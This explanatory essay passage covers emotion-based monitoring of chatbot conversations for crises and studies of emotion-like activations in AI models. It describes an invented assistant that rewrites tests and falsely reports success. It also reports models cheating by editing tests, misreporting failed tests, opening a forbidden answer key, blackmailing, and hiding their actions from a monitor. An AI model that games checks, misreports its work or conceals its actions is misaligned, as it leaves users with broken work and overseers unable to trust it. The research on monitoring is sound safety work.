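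Other psychologists disagree about how far the result extends. Lapate and Heller, in *Context matters for affective chronometry*, replied that the course of an emotion depends on its context. *Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* reports that instability still predicts symptoms after controlling for the intensity of negative emotion. By contrast, *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms* describes the added value of measures such as inertia as "mixed and often small". A sensible first test for any monitor that uses trends would be whether it predicts better than one that uses only the mean and standard deviation.

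### The arithmetic of rare events

Most conversations with an AI assistant involve no crisis, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. The table applies Kim and colleagues' Reddit results to a million conversations, for both the usual alarm rule (76.1% recall, 34.3% false positive rate) and the delayed alarm (68.4% recall, 26.7% false positive rate).

| Alarm rule | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
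|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1% | 7,610 | 339,600 | 2.2% |
| Delayed | 1% | 6,840 | 264,300 | 2.5% |
| Usual | 0.1% | 761 | 342,700 | 0.2% |
| Delayed | 0.1% | 684 | 266,700 | 0.3% |

If a reviewer spent one minute on each alarm, the alarms in the first row would take about 5,800 hours to review. The delayed alarm would save roughly 1,300 of those hours but would miss 770 more events.

The reason is easier to see with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

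odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is 2.2 for the usual Reddit rule, so an alarm only slightly more than doubles the odds. For Cerebral's triage system, the ratio is over 300. In live use, 0.55% of the messages to Cerebral concerned a crisis, and 66% of the system's alarms were right. At that base rate, 1.2% of the Reddit forecaster's alarms would be right.

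A forecaster with the same recall would need a false positive rate below 0.8% for half of its warnings to be correct at a base rate of 1%, and below 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%.

The Reddit rates probably overstate the problem, because they come from matched conversations on a forum where people go to argue. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe should be much less likely to set off an alarm.

Cerebral's system shows how much results can depend on the messages being screened. In the earlier test by Swaminathan and colleagues, it flagged 88% of the harmless messages. In live use, with the same threshold, it flagged about 3% of the harmless messages that had passed its word filter. The live messages must have been easier to classify, because the base rate doesn't affect the false positive rate and so can't explain the difference. They were also shorter, with a median of 170 characters compared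 with 204.

Suppose the Reddit forecaster's false positive rate fell to a tenth of its original value, or 3.4%, on ordinary chats. Its precision would be 18% at a base rate of 1% and 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. Its recall could also change, since a distressed user talking to a chatbot is very different from two people arguing about politics.

Misses are also difficult to count when crises are rare. If reviewers find no missed crisis among n randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that missed crises occur in less than about 3/n of all conversations. *Beyond Simulations* applies this rule to a random sample of 600 conversations, which gives a limit of 0.5%. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, a system could miss half of them and stay within that limit. If only 0.1% do, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 conversations and find no misses to show that a monitor misses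 fewer than one crisis in ten.

### Five conversations

Even with few false alarms, a monitor based on emotion would miss some kinds of danger entirely. For example, a monitor might score the valence of each user message and, after five messages, flag the conversation if the slope of the scores is below −0.15 per message and the latest score is below −0.5. Five invented users talk to the assistant.

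The first is a programmer whose app crashes every time she tries the assistant's latest fix, and who ends up writing in capitals. The second asks about sleeping badly and gradually reveals that he can't imagine things getting better. The third politely asks how to track his former girlfriend's phone without her noticing. The fourth is delighted because she believes her radio sends her messages from the future, and the assistant congratulates her. The fifth asks the assistant to repair a stock-keeping program. The assistant can't, so it changes the tests until they pass and reports that everything works, and the user thanks it.

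| Conversation | Valence of the user's messages | Slope | Flag? | Action needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at a bug | 0.0, −0.3, −0.5, −0.7, −0.8 | −0.20 | Yes | No |
| Growing despair | 0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.7 | −0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Calm request for harmful help | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| Cheerful delusion | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | +0.12 | No | Yes |
| Assistant that misbehaves politely | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | +0.11 | No | Yes |

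The monitor catches one of the four conversations that need action and raises one false alarm. It can't distinguish the programmer from the man in despair, because their slopes are identical and the programmer's last message is more negative than his. Arousal might help, since she is agitated and he sounds drained, but some people in despair are agitated too. What he writes about his future is better evidence than how negative or agitated he sounds.

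The content of the phone tracker's request makes it dangerous, and a model that reads the request could catch it at the first message. For the woman with the radio, the monitor would need to consider both her belief and the assistant's replies. Once another method has flagged two conversations, a trend in valence could still help reviewers choose which to open first.

In the last conversation, the user doesn't know about the problem, so nothing she writes reveals it. A monitor would have to check what the assistant did to the tests. It might also examine the assistant's internal workings.

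### Emotion-like states inside the model

In 2026, several teams looked for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates as it processes text. Patterns in these numbers can have effects like those of emotions, but the experiments don't settle whether the model feels anything.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a pattern that they call task badness. They had each of three models write short stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning an old piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. The researchers then calculated

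task badness direction = average activations for "badly" stories − average activations for "well" stories

and measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in that direction while it worked on something else.

The main experiment gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Over the ten turns before it cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The two groups of runs diverged about five turns before the cheating.

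The rise was a better sign of cheating than the level. The rise distinguished 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUC of 0.77, whereas 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level typical of cheating at some point. The direction can be split into a mood part, which overlaps with patterns for emotions such as desperation and shame, and a remainder related to the state of the task. The mood part alone had an AUC of 0.80, and the remainder 0.75.

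A live monitor would probably do worse. The researchers knew when the cheating happened in each cheating run and measured the rise up to that moment, but a monitor, like a forecaster on Reddit, would not know when or whether the event was coming. Even an AUC of 0.77 is modest. If the scores of honest and cheating runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that flagged 10% of the honest runs would catch about 41% of the cheating ones. If 1% of runs involved cheating, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

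A monitor that checked only the final state would also have rated the runs where Qwen cheated as healthier than those where it kept failing honestly. After Qwen cheated, task badness fell from 6.5% to 0.8% by the end of the run, while it stayed at 5.6% in the honest runs. A calm ending can similarly hide the danger in a crisis chat.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested whether the state helps cause the cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness from its activations reduced the rate to 39%. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model reported failed tests as passed. The moderate subtraction was about ten times as large as the natural rise, so the natural state probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

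The warning sign did not carry over well to other models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the same kind of task and none on a second one. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was just as high in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that a model's activations can contain warning signs that don't appear in its text. They rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times in a row, regardless of what it wrote, and then gave it a chance to break a rule. It did so 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening a forbidden answer key.

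Just before each opportunity, the researchers measured frustration and desperation in the activations. Higher levels of each were linked to more rule-breaking, even after adjusting for the number of rejections, but another model's rating of how frustrated the text sounded was not. The links were weak. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of rule-breaking by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% risk to 57%. Artificially increasing desperation did not increase rule-breaking, though the researchers increased it only slightly.

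In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported larger effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, pushing the model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, and its rate of cheating on tasks from 5% to 70%. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the desperation did not show in the model's writing while it cheated, so a monitor reading its tone would have missed the change. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds similar emotion patterns in two small open models and suggests using these patterns for early warnings.

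Peiris doubts that these patterns are the real cause. A model might instead be recognising a situation, such as running out of options, that people usually describe in emotional language. The desperation score would then drop once the model found any way forward, including a dishonest one. This explanation would also fit results for Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion patterns increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. Mood was the better predictor in Qwen, but this doesn't refute Peiris, because a mood pattern learned from stories may still contain information about the situation.

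For a monitor, the most important gap in the evidence is about deliberate concealment. Anthropic documented one case in which Claude Mythos Preview worked around a permission and used code that erased itself, and another in which it widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Peiris points out that the published analysis of these cases used other tools and gave no emotion scores. If the scores were flat, an emotion monitor could catch an assistant that cheats under pressure but miss one that calmly hides what it did.

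### Matching the action to the error rate

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if acting on it takes little effort and does little harm. The rule behind Cerebral's threshold applies to any action. If N is the number of false alarms worth accepting for each correct one, acting is justified when the probability that the alarm is correct is above 1/(N + 1). Apart from Cerebral's 20, the values of N below are invented.

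| Action | False alarms accepted per correct one | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | 200 | 0.5% |
| Offer of a helpline or other resources | 50 | 2.0% |
| Human review | 20 | 4.8% |
| Contact with a relative or the emergency services | 0.25 | 80% |

At a base rate of 1%, the Reddit forecaster's precision would be 2.2%, which is enough to justify a gentler reply and just enough to justify offering resources. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be too low for either. Cerebral's precision of 66% is easily enough to justify human review but not outside contact, so a reviewer should confirm the danger first, as OpenAI's staff do before alerting a parent.

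Even the mildest action has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues warn that needless interventions can disrupt legitimate disagreement, suppress minority views or feel intrusive. A gentler reply would not harm the angry programmer, but the woman with the radio might take it as more agreement.

A correct flag also has to lead to the right action. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians, who also specified what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one of the resources or safety steps the clinicians had asked for. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% it offered none.

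The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model met 74.6% of the calming criteria, so the median model is well below what current models can do. Better crisis detection would not close this gap, because these models had already detected the crisis.

### Dialect, privacy and hidden feelings

A monitor's overall error rate can hide much higher rates for some users. Suppose 10% of a million conversations are in a dialect that the monitor classifies less accurately, so that it wrongly flags 0.9% of them, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The dialect speakers would receive 900 of the 3,600 false alarms, or a quarter. Missed cases may be worse, as with the texter whose loneliness a model labelled "hopeful". Tran and colleagues caution that forecasters can reproduce biases in their training data, and recommend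 having humans supervise them and telling users when a forecast affects them. A company would also need to measure false alarms and missed cases separately for each group.

Tracking emotion over time intrudes more on privacy than checking single messages, because a detector can score a message and discard the result, while a trend over several weeks requires a record. Storing only the scores would keep the person's words private, but a record of someone's worst days is still sensitive. The benefit of tracking has to justify this loss of privacy, and on Reddit even the full text of the earlier conversation raised Gemma2's accuracy by only 2.3 points.

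People may also write differently once they know that software is checking their messages for distress. One ConvoWizard user avoided words that the program seemed to react to, and a teenager who fears a call to a parent has a stronger reason to avoid such words. Suppose 30 of 100 users in crisis stop mentioning the crisis. A detector with 98% recall would then find about 69 of the 100. Its measured recall would still be 98%, because reviewers would see no sign of crisis in the other 30 users' messages and so wouldn't count them as misses.

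Some users would also lose a place where they felt able to talk. The more severe the possible response, the more reason users have to hide, so an alert meant for the most dangerous cases could make those cases harder to find. Telling users in advance what triggers an alert, who reads it and what happens next might reassure some of them but would also show others what to avoid.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe a similar risk for AI models. Training a model not to express frustration might leave it just as likely to break rules and make the warning signs harder to detect. To check for this, they compared their retrained models with the original on identical conversations. The retrained models showed less frustration in both their activations and their wording, and they broke fewer rules. But most also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, so the improvement was largely general. Only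 two of the five training methods clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that followed rejection, and both made the model worse at correcting its own errors.
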